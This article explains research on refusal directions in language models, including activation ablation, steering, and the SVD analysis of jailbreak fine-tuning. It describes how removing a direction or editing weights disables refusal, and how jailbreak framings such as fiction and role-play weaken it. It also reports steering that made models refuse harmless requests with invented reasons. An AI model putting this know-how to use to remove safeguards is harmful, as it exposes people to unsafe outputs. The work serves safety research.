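# Cones and subspaces of refusal directions in language models

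## Refusal directions and the single-direction result of 2024

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that changes how often the model declines requests when a researcher adds or removes it. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary questions and decline harmful ones, but for some time researchers knew little about what inside a model separates the two behaviours. In June 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that in each of thirteen open models they had found one direction whose removal made the model comply with harmful requests and whose addition made it decline harmless ones. Later studies, including *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), have found further directions with the same two effects. Researchers still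 dispute how many there are, how they relate to each other, and whether each belongs to a separate mechanism.

### The residual stream and directions in it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all chat models, keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which is a fixed vector. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which can bring in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network called an MLP, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

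Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, because each layer only adds to it. They draw two consequences that matter for refusal. First, whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Second, the individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for anything. It is more natural to look for a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of all the coordinates, and many researchers suspect that models store concepts such as truth or sentiment as directions.

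The standard measure of how far two directions agree is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and |a| is the length of a. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, the cosine similarity of (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) is 1 because they differ only in length. The cosine similarity of (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0) is 0 because their dot product is 12 − 12 = 0.

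The residual stream of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 5,120 dimensions. In a space that large, unlike in three dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to orthogonal, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.014, positive or negative. A cosine similarity of 0.3 between two refusal directions would therefore look like weak agreement but be far higher than expected by chance.

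### Finding a direction, adding it and removing it

The idea of steering a model with such directions predates the refusal result. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) described a general way to read concepts, such as honesty and harmlessness, from a model's activations and use them to control its behaviour. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) built each steering vector from hundreds of contrasting pairs of prompts, where an earlier method had used a single pair, because averaging reduces noise. Nina Panickssery, the first author of that study and later a co-author of the refusal paper with Arditi and colleagues, first proposed looking for a linear refusal direction.

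The recipe for a difference-in-means (DIM) direction is short. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and average the activations at one layer and one token position. Do the same for harmless prompts. Subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 5, 1) and (6, 3, 3), and two harmless ones give (1, 1, 3) and (3, −1, 1). The means are (5, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 2), and their difference is r = (3, 4, 0). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector in the same direction, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third coordinate varies from prompt to prompt but has the same average in both sets, so it is 0 in r.

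The result depends on which prompts go into the two averages. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, uses the same formula but compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, a slightly different contrast from harmful against harmless prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal.

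Researchers can also find directions without a contrast by training a network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. They then have to work out what the features stand for and whether any of them affects refusal.

With a direction in hand there are two things to do with it. Activation addition, also called steering, shifts every activation by a multiple of the direction:

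x′ = x + αr

With α = 1, the harmless activation (1, 1, 3) becomes (4, 5, 3). Its component along r̂, which is its dot product with r̂, rises from 1.4 to 6.4. The activations for the two harmful prompts have components of 6.4 and 6.0, so the addition has moved the harmless activation to where the harmful ones are, at least along r̂.

Addition does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same α can have different effects on different prompts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this as a major limitation. For example, a prompt that already had a component of 7 would end up at 12, further out than anything in the sample.

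Directional ablation removes the component instead, whatever its size:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

A new harmful activation, x = (5, 5, 1), has a component of 3 + 4 = 7 along r̂. Subtracting 7 times r̂, which is (4.2, 5.6, 0), leaves (0.8, −0.6, 1). The dot product of this with r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so no component along r̂ remains. The components at right angles to r̂, including the third coordinate, are unchanged.

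Arditi and colleagues add r at all token positions, but only at the layer they extracted it from. They ablate it at every layer and position, since a later layer could otherwise write it back into the residual stream.

A direction mediates refusal if adding it raises refusal of harmless requests and removing it lowers refusal of harmful ones. These two tests are not redundant, because only addition depends on the direction's sign. Replacing r̂ with −r̂ in the ablation formula gives the same output, (0.8, −0.6, 1), since the two minus signs cancel. Ablation therefore depends only on the line through the origin that contains r̂. But adding −r to the harmless activation (1, 1, 3) moves it to (−2, −3, 3), away from the harmful prompts.

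### Subspaces and cones

When a model has more than one refusal direction, the literature mostly describes the set as a cone or a subspace. Both shapes can be illustrated with two basis vectors, b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0).

The subspace they span contains every combination λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ with any real weights, which here is the whole plane of vectors (λ₁, λ₂, 0). The cone contains only the combinations in which neither weight is negative, which is one quarter of that plane. The vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) belongs to both, while (0.6, −0.8, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8, 0) belong only to the subspace, the latter lying in the cone's mirror image. The cone's share of the subspace halves with each added basis vector at right angles to the others, so a cone on five of them takes up only a thirty-second of the subspace they span.

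Wollschläger and colleagues define a refusal cone as the set of all non-negative combinations of some basis vectors, excluding the zero vector, and require every direction in it to mediate refusal. They require non-negative weights so that each direction in the cone strengthens refusal when added to the model's activations. A negative weight could make one basis vector counteract another.

A toy model illustrates the difference. It refuses whenever the first two coordinates of its activation sum to more than 6.5, so it handles all four prompts above correctly (the harmful ones sum to 9, the harmless ones to 2). We can test five unit directions by ablating each from the activation of a harmful prompt, (5, 5, 1), and adding each, scaled to length 5, to that of a harmless prompt, (1, 1, 3).

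| Direction | Harmful prompt after ablation | Harmless prompt after addition | Mediates refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ = (1, 0, 0) | (0, 5, 1): answers | (6, 1, 3): refuses | yes |
| b₂ = (0, 1, 0) | (5, 0, 1): answers | (1, 6, 3): refuses | yes |
| r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 1): answers | (4, 5, 3): refuses | yes |
| −r̂ = (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 1): answers | (−2, −3, 3): answers | no |
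| (0.6, −0.8, 0) | (5.6, 4.2, 1): refuses | (4, −3, 3): answers | no |

On these two prompts, every direction in the cone, that is, every non-negative mixture of b₁ and b₂, passes both tests. The direction −r̂ passes the ablation test but fails the addition test. Ablation results alone therefore cannot distinguish a cone from the cone of opposite directions, so a claim about cones in particular also needs addition results.

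### Removing one direction or several

"The model has several refusal directions" can mean two things. It may mean that removing any one of them, such as b₁ or b₂ in the toy model above, is enough to stop refusal. Or it may mean that refusal continues until all of them are removed.

The toy model becomes one of the second sort if it refuses whenever *either* of the first two coordinates exceeds 3.5. Removing b₁ from the harmful (5, 5, 1) leaves (0, 5, 1), which the model still refuses because of the second coordinate. Removing only b₂ leaves (5, 0, 1), which it refuses because of the first. The model answers only when both are removed, leaving (0, 0, 1). An experimenter who ablated b₁ and b₂ one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

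Ablating a single direction tests whether removing it alone is enough to suppress refusal. Detecting a backup arrangement, in which other directions sustain refusal after one is removed, requires joint ablation, the removal of several directions in the same run. The results of the two tests are not interchangeable. A paper that finds fifty directions, each of which suppresses refusal when ablated alone, if anything shows that one removal is enough, not that the model needs fifty. Real models can also fall between these cases, with each single removal reducing refusal partially and joint removal reducing it further.

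Refusal directions can also overlap. Let s = (0.8, 0.6, 0), whose cosine similarity with r̂ is 0.96. An activation with a component of 10 along s, namely (8, 6, 0), keeps a component of only about 0.8 along s after r̂ is ablated. Ablating either r̂ or s may therefore suppress refusal because it removes most of the other, in which case counting them as two discoveries would overstate the result. If two directions are not orthogonal, ablating the first and then the second restores a little of the component along the first, so a joint ablation has to project out the whole subspace they span.

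### Measuring refusal

All of this requires a way to tell whether a model has refused. A simple way is to search its answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues call the result a refusal score. They also use a safety score from a judge model, Llama Guard 2, which Meta fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe.

Checks for refusal phrases and for harmful content can give conflicting results. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, a modified Llama-3 70B offered to help but then explained that the Earth is round, so its response contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. A modified Qwen 72B opened with a standard refusal but then supplied an outline of what it had declined to give. A response can also look harmful without being so, such as a modified Gemma 7B's recipe for a "bomb" made with baking soda and citric acid.

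Most later papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge model scores as answered. This rate depends on both the judge and the prompts, which vary between papers. HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, comes with its own classifier, while Wollschläger and colleagues use a judge fine-tuned for the StrongREJECT benchmark on a different set of prompts. The difference between an ASR of 60% in one paper and 70% in another may therefore come only from the judges and prompts. Test sets are also often small. With 100 prompts, an ASR of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

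Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Models tend to over-refuse requests that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Benchmarks like XSTest and OR-Bench collect such requests. A direction could raise refusal of harmful prompts by raising refusal of all prompts, and only a test on harmless prompts would reveal that.

### The experiments of June 2024

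Arditi and colleagues studied open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters: Qwen (four sizes), Yi (two), Gemma (two), Llama-2 (three) and Llama-3 (two). Developers had aligned the Qwen and Yi models by fine-tuning on examples, and the other three families by preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Including both groups was useful because a finding that held for only one training method would have been much less interesting.

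For each model, they computed DIM directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token between the user's instruction and the model's reply. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions, of which the experiment needed one.

The researchers chose the direction by testing candidates on a small validation set. Generating full answers for every candidate would have taken too long, so they measured refusal by a proxy, the log-odds that the reply's first token is one that usually begins that model's refusals. Adding a candidate had to make the model more likely than not to refuse harmless instructions, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. Of the candidates that met both conditions, they chose the one whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful instructions.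 They excluded the last layers because a direction from there might have only the superficial effect of stopping the model from producing the word "I".

The chosen directions came from between roughly a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network. In nine of the thirteen models, the best position was the last token before the reply. The directions varied widely in how strongly they induced refusal, even among those that passed selection. In Llama-3 8B, the average log-odds of refusing a harmless instruction rose to 7.7, practically a certainty, while in Llama-3 70B they reached 0.13, a probability of about 53%.

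#### Suppressing refusal

The unmodified models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, another standard test set. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers in all thirteen models. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal score dropped from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. Most of the answers still rated safe were presumably harmless answers rather than refusals, as in the flat-Earth example.

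They also made the change permanent by editing the model's weights so that no layer can write to the direction, which is mathematically the same as ablating it on every run. This let them compare ASRs on 159 HarmBench requests. The results, in per cent, look less uniform than the headline:

| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
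| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

A system prompt is an instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Llama-2's system prompt has lengthy instructions to be safe and ethical, while Qwen's only instructs the model to be a helpful assistant. With its own system prompt, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to fewer than one in twenty requests even after its refusal direction was removed.

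Arditi and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompt explained the difference. They gave the Llama-2 prompt to the modified Qwen models, whose attack success rate hardly changed (75.5% for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B). They then tried twelve different system prompts on both 7B models. Qwen averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and Llama-2 averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3. They tentatively suggest that Llama-2 is more responsive to system prompts. That seems right, but it complicates the claim in the paper's title that a single direction mediates refusal. If a written instruction can restore safe behaviour in a model that can no longer represent the refusal direction, then at least Llama-2 has some way of not answering that does not depend on that direction.

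#### Inducing refusal

Adding the direction to 100 harmless instructions made the models decline ordinary requests and make up reasons for doing so. Gemma 7B would not list the health benefits of yoga, which it described as potentially harmful, and it refused to list English verbs, saying this would be illegal and unethical. These justifications suggest that the addition does more than force an apologetic opening, since the model continues as if the request were dangerous.

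Llama-3 8B with its refusal direction ablated still repeated a refusal sentence word for word when asked to. So ablation doesn't merely block the stock phrases, but acts on something earlier than the choice of words.

#### Side effects

The intervention stopped models from refusing without making them much less capable. On standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, the modified models lost less than one percentage point on average, and most of the changes were within noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which fell by 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Yi 34B also showed some significant drops.

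All thirteen models, however, scored between 1.0 and 5.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the kinds of questions models refuse. When asked why the government lies about alien spacecraft, the unmodified Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the modified one began listing possible motives. This change could be called a side effect or part of the same behaviour, depending on what one thinks the direction represents.

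They also compared ablation with subtracting r, which suppresses refusal about equally well but degrades the model's other output more. On text that the unmodified Llama-3 8B had written in reply to harmless instructions, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) was 0.195 without intervention, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under subtraction. Subtraction does more damage because it pushes harmless prompts outside the normal range. In the toy example, ablation moves the harmless vector (1, 1, 3) from a component of 1.4 along r̂ to 0, while subtraction moves it to −3.6, where neither harmful nor harmless prompts normally lie.

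#### What the direction represents

Intervening on a direction can change a model's behavior even if the model never normally uses that direction. There is some evidence that the refusal direction does matter in normal operation. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful prompts have a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues appended a string known to trick the model into complying, the similarity fell to about the level of harmless prompts. Random strings of the same length had no such effect. The researchers tested only one such string in one small model, and they present the result as preliminary.

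Arditi and colleagues also looked for the direction in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. In all four pairs of base and chat models they examined, the base model already had the direction, and it responded to harmful prompts much as it did in the chat model. Base models do not refuse harmful requests, so the direction is unlikely to have represented refusal at that stage. It may have represented something closer to "this is harmful", which safety training then connected to refusal. Arditi and colleagues say they named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and that it might represent harm, danger, or nothing with a simple name. They also limit their claim to the models they tested and warn that it may not hold for larger or proprietary ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, adds that the original demonstration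 was in English.

### Why one sufficient direction need not be the only one

Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. This is fair in the sense defined by their two tests, with some allowance for Llama-2. But "necessary" here means that refusal mostly stops when the direction is removed, and more than one direction can be necessary in that sense.

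The procedure scored a large set of candidate directions and kept the best one. It would have returned exactly one vector per model however many candidates passed the tests, so it could not establish how many directions mediate refusal. Every candidate was a difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so the procedure could not find a direction that mediates refusal but does not lie along one of these differences. Arditi and colleagues call the paper an existence proof of a direction that mediates refusal, and leave better ways of extracting one to others.

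The two toy models show that passing both tests doesn't determine how many quantities control refusal. Under the sum rule, r̂ passes both tests, and so do b₁ and b₂, which are orthogonal to each other, even though refusal depends on a single quantity. Under the either-or rule, there are two separate detectors, and r̂ still passes both tests. Ablating it turns the harmful (5, 5, 1) into (0.8, −0.6, 1), which sets off neither detector, because typical harmful prompts raise both coordinates together and the difference in means captures this joint rise. The second detector would show up only on less typical prompts. For example, a harmful prompt at (8, 1, 2) has a first coordinate of 4.64 after the ablation, and the model still refuses it.

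The 2024 result is compatible with one mechanism that many directions can affect, and equally with several mechanisms that removing one direction switches off at once. To tell these apart, researchers have to look for directions that averaging would miss, then remove them individually and together.

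## February 2025: a dominant direction with secondary ones for role-play and fiction

Averaging over harmful prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did, can hide a direction that matters for only some of them. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues searched for such directions by fine-tuning a chat model to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past safety training, and comparing its activations before and after. They report a dominant direction that largely governs whether the model refuses, and weaker directions, orthogonal to it, that respond to features of the jailbreaks such as fictional framing and role-play.

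### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

Take one prompt and one layer. Let x be the activation before fine-tuning, at the position of the first token of the reply, and let T(x) be the activation in the same place afterwards. Pan and colleagues fit the linear map that best predicts the second from the first, by least squares over the training prompts:

T(x) ≈ Wx + b

Here W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. If fine-tuning had changed nothing at this layer, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b would be zero. W − I is therefore the part of the change that depends on the prompt.

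The next step is a singular value decomposition (SVD) of W − I, which breaks the matrix into a sum of simple operations:

(W − I)x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each term measures how much of x lies along an input direction v, multiplies that by a singular value σ, and adds that much of an output direction u. The input directions are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the output directions. The term with the largest singular value comes first. Pan and colleagues keep the leading input directions and call them components, so L14-C6 is the sixth component at layer 14. The first component at each layer is the dominant direction, and the rest are secondary, or "non-dominant".

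Suppose fine-tuning turns every activation (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₁, x₂ + x₃, x₃ + 3x₁), a shift of (0, x₃, 3x₁). For example, (2, 1, 1) shifts by (0, 1, 6) and becomes (2, 2, 7). The map from activation to shift has singular values 3, 1 and 0. Its dominant component is (1, 0, 0) because the first coordinate determines the largest part of the shift, even though the shift lies mostly along the third coordinate.

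Pan and colleagues define the safety residual space as the span of the shifts, but they analyse the vectors that the shifts depend on. In this example, the shifts span the second and third coordinates, while the components span the first and third. The analysis also leaves out b. If fine-tuning shifted every prompt towards refusal by the same amount, as activation addition does, that shift would be in b and the components would not show it.

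An SVD does not determine the sign of each component, since flipping the signs of both u and v gives the same matrix. The result is therefore a subspace, unlike the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues describe, in which signs matter.

Pan and colleagues' proof that every direction in the space helps the model meet its training objective is flawed. They argue that if a direction were useless, one could project it out without changing the objective's value, which would contradict the assumption that training has converged. But if the model scores as well as possible both with and without the direction, both versions are optimal, and training could have converged to the one that keeps it. Training can therefore leave behind changes that don't affect the objective, so experiments are needed to determine whether a given component matters.

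### Effective rank

A matrix the size of W − I has thousands of singular values, most of them small. Effective rank is the number of components it takes to account for a chosen share τ of the total, counted in squared singular values:

k = the smallest r for which (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

If the singular values are 9, 3, 3 and 1, their squares are 81, 9, 9 and 1, which add up to 100. The first component accounts for 81% of the total, the first two for 90%, and the first three for 99%. The effective rank is therefore 1 at τ = 0.80, 2 at τ = 0.90 and 3 at τ = 0.95. Four equal singular values would give an effective rank of 4 at all of these thresholds. An effective rank that stays at 1 as τ rises means that one component is much larger than the rest.

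Pan and colleagues describe this as the share of the activation shift's variance that the components explain. This description is exact only if activations vary equally in every direction. A component with a large singular value contributes little to the shifts if the prompts' activations hardly vary along it.

### The fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it further on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. They made harmful prompts by applying six known jailbreak techniques and two of their own to requests from StrongREJECT, then added plain harmful requests to complete the set. The harmless prompts came from OR-Bench.

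They used two training methods. Safety supervised fine-tuning (SSFT) trains the model to produce a given output for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies, one marked as better. Here the better reply was a refusal for harmful prompts and an answer for harmless ones. In the main text they say that SSFT trained the model to refuse, but in the appendix they say that it trained the model to label prompts as safe or unsafe.

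Fine-tuning worked, at least on the techniques it covered. The average StrongREJECT score, which rates how harmful the replies are from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 to 0.05, and the model's refusal accuracy rose to 90%. The 0.65 is hard to reproduce, since the eight per-technique scores in the appendix average about 0.38 before training. They range from 0.744 for PAIR, a technique in which one language model rewrites a request until another answers it, to 0.000 for a technique that scrambles the text. The scrambled prompts had a pass rate of 0.78 before training, presumably because the model neither refused nor understood them.

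With SSFT, the model quickly learned to recognise PAIR prompts. The score for these prompts fell to 0.142 with ten training examples of each technique and to 0.004 with twenty. With 160 examples, however, the model seems to have become more likely to refuse harmless requests. A figure that appears to be its accuracy on harmless OR-Bench prompts fell from 0.957 before training to 0.881. Under DPO, it rose to 0.983.

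### How many directions changed, and what they predict

Under SSFT, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers at every threshold Pan and colleagues tried. It then rose to a peak around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. Under DPO, it kept rising through the last layer. They interpret the rank of 1 in the early layers to mean that safety training adds no new directions there, and suggest that DPO's paired replies lead to more varied outputs. There may be a simpler explanation for the difference at the last layer. If SSFT trained the model to open its reply with one of two labels, the activation at that position only needs to encode the choice between them just before the output.

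To test whether the dominant direction tracks refusal, the researchers used it as a linear classifier. They measured each activation's component along the direction and used that number to predict whether the model would refuse. For comparison, they did the same with a probe vector, a refusal direction like that of Arditi and colleagues. Both predicted refusal with high accuracy in later layers, but the probe was better in early layers.

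They then searched the first 100 components at each layer for the best single predictor. The best components came closer to the probe's accuracy, although their cosine similarity with the probe was near zero. Picking the best of 100 candidates inflates the measured accuracy, but the same kind of search found no component that predicted refusal when it used the trained model's activations without comparing them to the earlier model's. Pan and colleagues conclude that several orthogonal directions carry information about refusal and that the probe is an aggregate of them.

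The near-zero similarities are hard to reconcile with the conclusion about the probe. A vector made of four orthogonal directions in equal parts has a cosine similarity of 1/√4 = 0.5 with each. With 100 directions in equal parts, the similarity would still be 0.1, several times the typical value for random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions. The probe is therefore unlikely to be a mixture of a handful of components, but it could be a very even mixture of a great many or lie mostly outside their span.

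Prediction is also much weaker evidence than mediation. In the training data, only harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreak prompts, while the harmless ones were ordinary questions. A direction that detected only an invented persona or a fictional setting would therefore predict refusal fairly well in this data, even though it didn't respond to harm and might not affect refusal.

### Giving the directions a meaning

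An SVD produces directions without showing what they represent. The logit lens, an earlier method for interpreting directions, lists the vocabulary words whose output vectors are closest to a given direction. Pan and colleagues argue that this method suits their components poorly because the components need not resemble any word's vector. They instead look for the words in a prompt that activate a component.

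For this they adapt layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output score among its inputs by working backwards one layer at a time. Its main rule is conservation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) formulates this as a requirement that the contributions in each layer add up to the output score. If a score of 5 is the sum of 6 from one input and −1 from another, those are their relevances, and the method then divides the 6 and the −1 among the inputs one layer further back. A negative relevance means that an input lowered the score.

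Pan and colleagues take the squared length of an activation's projection onto one component and trace shares of it, called relevance, back to earlier parts of the computation. They can trace it to the words of the prompt, which suggests what the component responds to, or to the components of an earlier layer, which suggests which of them contribute to it. In the second case, they first approximate the earlier activation as a weighted sum of its leading components, discard the relevance of the part the sum misses, and average over the training prompts.

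The paper's main example is a handwritten prompt that combines a rule-breaking persona for ChatGPT, an imaginary study of how online communities promote divisive ideologies, and an instruction to begin with a cheerful yes. Four components at layer 14 respond to different parts of the prompt. L25-C1 is the dominant direction at layer 25.

| Component | Most relevant tokens | Relevance to L25-C1 | Removed on its own? |
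|---|---|---|---|
| L14-C1 | divisive, ideologies, PT, not | 0.517 | no |
| L14-C2 | Imagine, fictional, hypothetical | −0.108 | no |
| L14-C5 | Chat, G, PT | 0.094 | no |
| L14-C6 | happy, help, Imagine | 0.086 | yes |

The dominant component, L14-C1, responds mainly to the harmful subject and contributes by far the most to the later dominant direction. L14-C2 responds to hypothetical framing. Its relevance is about a fifth as large as that of L14-C1 and has the opposite sign, which Pan and colleagues read as lowering the probability of refusal. On this reading, presenting a request as fiction still helps the attacker after the model has learned to refuse many such requests. The logit lens gives much less coherent results for L14-C2, with "safety", "help" and "happy" among its top words. L14-C5 responds to the name ChatGPT and contributes to refusal, probably because role-play jailbreaks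 in the training data often mention that name.

The labels separate the directions more cleanly than the token lists do. "PT", the last fragment of "ChatGPT", is among the top tokens for both L14-C1 and L14-C5, and "Imagine" appears for both L14-C2 and L14-C6. One prompt also cannot show whether L14-C2 responds to fiction in general or to the phrasing of particular jailbreaks. Testing L14-C2 on a set of harmless stories and thought experiments would be a natural way to check.

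A squared length is the same whichever way the projection points, so a negative relevance means only that L14-C2 makes the projection onto L25-C1 smaller. A smaller projection means less refusal if the prompts the model refuses lie further from zero along L25-C1 than the ones it answers, but the relevance score alone does not show whether they do.

A more general difficulty is that relevance propagation is an approximation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP, the variant that Pan and colleagues build on, and gives a small example of how it can go wrong. The product 2 × 3 × 4 is 24, and setting any input to zero lowers it by 24. The propagation rule splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. The inputs therefore receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes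 2 × (3 × 4), although the function is the same.

You et al. also compared AttnLRP's scores with the effect of removing each word, using BERT, a small older language model, on two sets of reviews, and found correlations of 0.22 and 0.25. AttnLRP did much better when they removed words cumulatively in order of relevance, which suggests that its ranking of words is more reliable than the exact scores. If this carries over to Llama, which they did not test, the lists of tokens in the table are more reliable than a figure like −0.108.

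Pan and colleagues use the same method to trace the components from layer to layer. In early layers, each component draws on several components from the layer before. In later layers, each draws mostly on its counterpart in the previous layer. For example, L20-C1 gets most of its relevance from L19-C1. Accuracy in predicting harmfulness levels off after layer 15, but the predictions grow more confident through the final layer. This suggests that the model combines several cues early and then strengthens the result.

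### Removing the directions

When Pan and colleagues removed only L25-C1 during generation, the fine-tuned model completely lost its ability to refuse. When they removed only L14-C6, it stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused the other kinds of jailbreak. PAIR prompts typically set up an imaginary scenario and include an instruction to begin by agreeing, which fits the tokens that L14-C6 responds to.

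This selective effect is the best evidence in the paper for more than one direction. In the toy models above, removing a direction either stopped refusal of a typical harmful prompt or did nothing. L14-C6 is a third case, a direction necessary for refusing one family of prompts but not others. Pooling all the jailbreaks into one test set would have shown only a modest drop in refusal, which an experimenter could easily have dismissed.

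Removing these directions did not obviously break the model. On ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 7.10 for the original model and 6.59 after SSFT. It rose to 7.04 without L25-C1, the dominant direction, and to 7.32 without L14-C6, the narrow secondary one. The slightly larger rise for L14-C6 is a little surprising if that direction serves only to recognise one jailbreak technique.

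Pan and colleagues do not report a comparison with a random direction of the same size, which would show how much of the effect would come from any disturbance of the activations. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), a study of how questioning a proposition weakens a model's later refusal, includes such a control. Shifting activations along a refusal direction restored refusal in 11 of 13 selected cases, compared with 1 of 13 for a random direction of equal size. For L14-C6, the model still refused other jailbreaks, which partly makes up for the missing control because general damage would probably have affected those refusals too.

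It is less clear whether L14-C6 acts *through* the dominant direction, L25-C1. Its relevance to L25-C1 is only 0.086, but that is an average over the training prompts, and a component active on one family of prompts can have a low average and still be decisive for that family. The removal experiment doesn't settle the question because it measured only refusal, which could have dropped by a route that bypasses L25-C1. A direct test would be to remove L14-C6, restore the projection onto L25-C1 to its former value, and check whether refusal returns.

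Pan and colleagues came closest to such a test when they suppressed most of the secondary components together. To preserve refusal of plainly harmful requests, they spared the dominant components and any others whose correlation with harmfulness exceeded 0.7. The model refused less, and the projections of harmful prompts onto the dominant direction changed. The secondary directions, taken together, therefore influence the dominant one.

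Suppressing the inputs to the dominant direction reduced refusal, but it also moved harmful prompts' projections onto that direction further from those of harmless prompts. If refusal simply followed the dominant projection, the harmful prompts' projections should have moved closer to the harmless ones. Either refusal does not depend on the dominant projection in any simple way, or the intervention pushed activations so far from their normal range that the projection no longer means what it usually does. Both possibilities weaken the account in which secondary directions promote or suppress a dominant one, which then determines whether the model refuses.

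Rewording jailbreaks to avoid the tokens with the highest relevance also lowered refusal. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training partly teaches models to recognise surface patterns.

The paper's most memorable findings concern L14-C2, for hypothetical framing, and L14-C5, for role-play, but neither direction was tested causally on its own. Their roles are inferred from relevance scores. Both were presumably among the components suppressed together, but that experiment cannot show what either contributes. L14-C6 and L25-C1 have passed a removal test, though L14-C6 passed only for PAIR prompts. A direction that mediates refusal must also pass an addition test, and none of the four has done so because all the reported interventions are removals.

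### What the space contains

The safety residual space describes a change in a model, which is narrower than everything involved in the model's refusal. Pan and colleagues note that a feature the model already had, such as the ability to recognise toxic content, needs no new training and may not appear. Their starting model already refused plainly harmful requests, so they decomposed only the effect of the extra training that taught it to refuse jailbreaks. The secondary directions for fiction and role-play may therefore reflect the choice of jailbreaks in the training set, and a different set could have produced different directions. Pan and colleagues expect the effective rank to grow with more varied data and larger models.

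The researchers report the geometry for only one model. They repeated the DPO training on Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B and found similar improvements in safety, though both models were worse at recognising unfamiliar jailbreaks. Similar behaviour after training doesn't establish that these models have the same arrangement of directions.

It is even less clear that the directions are specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They applied an SVD to the change in a model's *weights* during alignment or safety training. They then trained the resulting models further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of this new weight change that lay in the leading singular directions. Compared with keeping as much of the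 change in random directions, this made the models trained on mathematics better at it and led those trained on harmful answers to give more harmful answers. They conclude that any change in the leading directions has a large effect on behaviour, whatever the change is for.

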